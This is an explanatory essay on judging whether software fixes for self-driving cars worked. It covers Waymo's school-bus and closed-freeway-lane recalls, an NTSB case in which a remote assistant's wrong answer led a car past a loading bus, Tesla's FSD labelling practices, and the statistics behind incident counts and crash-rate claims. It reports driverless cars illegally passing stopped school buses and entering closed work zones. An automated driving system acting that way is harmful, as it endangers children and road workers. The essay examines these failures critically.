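A school year has about 36 weeks of classes, so two violations would push the answer into the next one.

A good fix can easily fail this test. An update that removes 90% of violations has only a 5% chance of going 20 weeks without one. The chance is 22% for an update that removes 95% of violations and 74% for one that removes 99%.

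The starting rate is also uncertain. The district's average came from only 19 violations, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.3 a week. At 0.9 a week, two weeks would pass without a violation about one time in six by chance alone.

### Counting encounters instead of weeks

Violations per week are a poor measure even outside the school holidays, because fleets grow. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. With that growth, an unchanged number of violations per week would mean about a third fewer per car. Counting violations per mile accounts for fleet growth, but it treats a mile on a freeway at midnight the same as a mile past a school at eight in the morning.

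As in a staged release, it is better to count encounters, which here are the times a car comes upon a stopped bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. After $n$ encounters without a violation, the upper limit on the failure rate is $3/n$, so it takes 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the car fails less than once in 1,000.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in a January 2026 statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". That is far more than the 40 a week assumed in the earlier examples, but he didn't say how many of the buses were stopped with their signals on. If 1,000 a week were, the whole fleet could complete 3,000 clean encounters in three weeks.

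A car that fails to recognise a bus may not log the encounter, so encounters need to be counted from an independent source. Austin has such a source for violations, because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the cars that stopped properly.

The same cameras allow a rough comparison with human drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, or roughly 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week is about 0.8% of that total. Its cars broke the law less often than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and Waymo's share of those encounters isn't public.

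Fatal crashes require far more driving to assess. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how much, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the American rate. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

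Waymo was driving two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. The software changes much faster than that. Waymo replaced the release that introduced its school-bus fault with a corrected one after eleven weeks, enough time to drive about 22 million miles at the same rate.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo had previously added features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. This was a regression in which an update to one part of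 the system changed the effect of another. Waymo did not state in the filing which of these parts were learned, or whether the remedy changed data, network weights or code.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company later identified this as the first known case. A media report of an incident in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analysing a rise in illegal passes, and on 30 October a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule.

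Waymo installed the hotfix car by car between 5 and 17 November, along with other changes to how its cars behave near school buses. Every affected car had the update when the company filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. By 20 November, the district had recorded five more violations. In one, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the hotfix yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo not drive from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning or from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News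 that Waymo "disagreed".

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his car park and buses for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Using different makes was sensible, but a car park has no oncoming traffic, median or morning rush. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards.

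The district's count reached 24 by the middle of January, five more than on 20 November. Nearly eight weeks had passed, but probably only about five were school weeks because of the holidays. At the old rate, we would expect seven or eight violations in five weeks, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The January count is therefore compatible with a modest improvement or with none. A 90% cut looks very unlikely, because we would then expect far fewer than five violations.

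### The same behaviour from another cause

One of the January violations had a different cause from the recalled fault, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is the federal board that investigates transport accidents. It can recommend changes but not order them.

On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

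The hotfix stopped the system from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a bus with its signals on. It couldn't help much if the car accepted a human assistant's wrong answer that the signals were off. To prevent that, Waymo might have to change how it trains its assistants, what they see before answering, or how much weight the car gives their answers. Retraining the driving policy might make the car ask less often, but it wouldn't correct a wrong answer.

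The recall also covered only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then set off too soon. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, which fits that description. But Hafezizadeh also said that some cars didn't stop at all, which is a different fault, or at least the same fault appearing at a different stage.

| Incidents | What the car did | Publicly known cause |
|---|---|---|
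| The recalled fault, September to November 2025 | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | It judged that it was blocking a priority vehicle |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, asked for help, then drove on | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
| Others after 17 November 2025 | Passed a stopped bus | Not public |

A fix can therefore remove one cause completely while the behaviour, and the danger to children crossing the road, continues. Suppose one cause produces 1.2 violations a week and another produces 0.3, for the total of 1.5 that Austin reported. If an update removes only the first cause, there is a 55% chance that the next two weeks will pass without a violation. The developer would probably conclude that the problem was over, and the next violation would look like a failure of the update. To find out whether the update failed or a different cause was responsible, engineers can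 replay each new incident with the old and new software and check whether the car again wrongly decides that it is in the way.

NHTSA is now investigating the causes of school bus incidents involving Waymo cars. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate, into 2,895 of the cars. The query (RQ26006) replaced the investigation of October 2025. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The query may lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

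"Most" can mislead here, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and almost a year passed between that date and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the 36 or so school weeks that followed, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the actual numbers are not public, because NHTSA marked the total as confidential. However, even one incident after the fix shows that the behaviour had not disappeared.

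Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that this referred specifically to school-bus citations. The statement is consistent with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March.

If the statement is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall filing came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. April to early November contains about 20 school weeks, and that many without a citation would support a cut of about 91%. The fleet also grew, which strengthens the evidence. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and a police officer who decides to issue it. Education Week reports that the Austin and Atlanta districts reported violations to local police, who issued the citations. In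 a city where nobody reports violations, Waymo's cars could pass school buses illegally without adding to the count. The November hotfix also can't be credited with an improvement that began in March.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recall followed a similar course, with more attempts at a fix. NHTSA published Waymo's account of the spring incidents and the June remedy, and Rivers reports the autumn incidents from the later recall documents:

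| Date in 2026 | Waymo cars that entered a closed lane or work zone |
|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 |
| 9 November | 3 |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing the entrance ramps and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. In May, cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, as in Phoenix, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The latter is a conflict between aims and could occur even when the car has recognised the cones.

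Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, slow down near them, and give them more priority over other hazards. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless Waymo had the update.

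Fourteen weeks passed between the return to freeways and 1 October. It isn't public whether any car entered a closed lane in that time. Even if none did, that would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula $3/T$ assumes that incidents are independent, and these plainly weren't. Five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven on another, and a single badly understood closure can affect every car that reaches it. It is therefore safer to count days with incidents rather than individual cars. The spring had three such days in a little over five weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. Fourteen weeks without one would reduce the upper limit on the rate to about 0.21 a week, which supports a cut of only a little more than half.

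Reported incidents of Waymo cars entering closed lanes averaged about 1.5 a week in the autumn up to 6 November. Waymo released another update that day to make such entries less common, according to AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026). Three more cars entered closed lanes three days later, but it isn't clear whether they had received the update.

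KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from driving or testing its autonomous cars on freeways from 11 November. The department cited three cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, probably the incidents of 9 November. It also cited a car that seemed to try to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

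Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo stopped driving on interstates nationwide on 18 November, although the order did not cover other states. Waymo then filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. For now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, similar to the operating limits used as an interim remedy in the flood recall. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and said it was still developing a software remedy.

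The June remedy did not end the behaviour. Waymo has not published a cause for the autumn incidents, so it is unclear whether the remedy corrected the causes it was designed for. The incidents could have come from closures marked in ways the software still didn't recognise, from the same conflict between hazards, or from something new. California's order treats them as one recurring problem, which makes sense for a regulator concerned with road workers' safety.

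Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already installed an update to fix this. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports both recalls. Cars encounter officers directing traffic much less often than they encounter lane closures, so it may take a long time to tell whether the update worked.

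### Tesla's labelling projects

Tesla's cars belong to its customers, and much less of its process for correcting driving behaviour is public. For an investigation published in May 2026, Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers watch clips from customers' cars and mark good and bad driving, and Tesla uses the labelled clips to train FSD. Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

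Four former employees said managers often started new labelling projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making mistakes. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another followed reports that cars had failed to stop at railway crossings. Five employees said engineers and managers gave speeding a low priority, although it appeared regularly in the clips. Tesla may not regard all speeding as a fault, since it has asked European regulators to let the car keep pace with faster traffic.

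Publicity is a reasonable way to discover faults that nobody has looked for, but a poor way to rank them. Choosing which faults to fix by their publicity also makes the fixes look more effective than they are. Suppose there are 50 kinds of mistake, and each leads to an average of ten complaints a month. By chance alone, the worst of the 50 in any month will typically have about 18. If a company starts a project to fix that one, complaints will probably fall to about ten the next month even if the project achieves nothing. To avoid being misled, a developer can leave out the month that prompted the project and compare the months after the fix with a longer period before it.

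Two of the former employees said each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Screens in the Utah office showed how far cars drove between interventions by human drivers, and one of the employees said the figure moved "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Regressions could explain this pattern, and the experiments on retrained networks make them plausible, but some of the variation could be noise. Even if an update changed nothing, about half of the 50 kinds of mistake would be more frequent the next month by chance, and about half less frequent. The number of interventions also depends on where people drive and how cautious they are. Without the counts behind these figures, the former employees' account can't show how much of the variation came from the software.

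Before launching its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, Tesla filmed the service area for months, and labellers marked up the recordings. One former employee said the routes covered a limited area so that Tesla could train the software on specific manoeuvres on particular streets, and added, "You can't get creative outside of that." If so, a low rate of faults in that zone would be evidence only that the car had learned those streets.

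In a 2023 recall, Tesla updated Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, to detect inattentive drivers better and alert them. As of May 2026, NHTSA was still investigating whether the update was enough. It was also investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD had run red lights or turned into oncoming traffic.

### What overall crash records can show

Waymo and Tesla both answer criticism by citing their crash records. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers mentions in reporting the November recalls. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, Peña told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Tesla executives said in 2025 that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and the company later lowered that claim to seven times.

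Waymo's comparison is much better than the other one. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type, and publishes the results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals. The data still come from Waymo, but others can examine the method.

Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag inflated with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, which includes many milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas with driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, compared with ten times in Tesla's calculation.

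Benedetti cautioned that even this does not make FSD three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more safety features. FSD does most of its driving on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on or had switched off in the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. A human supervises FSD and may prevent crashes the software would have caused, so the figure measures the software and the supervisor together.

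Even a sound crash record can't show whether a particular fix has held. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still break the school-bus law, and Waymo knew of no collision from the recalled fault. If one illegal pass in 10,000 ended with the car hitting a child, Austin's 1.5 violations a week, or about 54 per school year, would lead to one such collision in roughly 185 years. The city's crash record would therefore look the same for decades whether or not Waymo had removed the fault.
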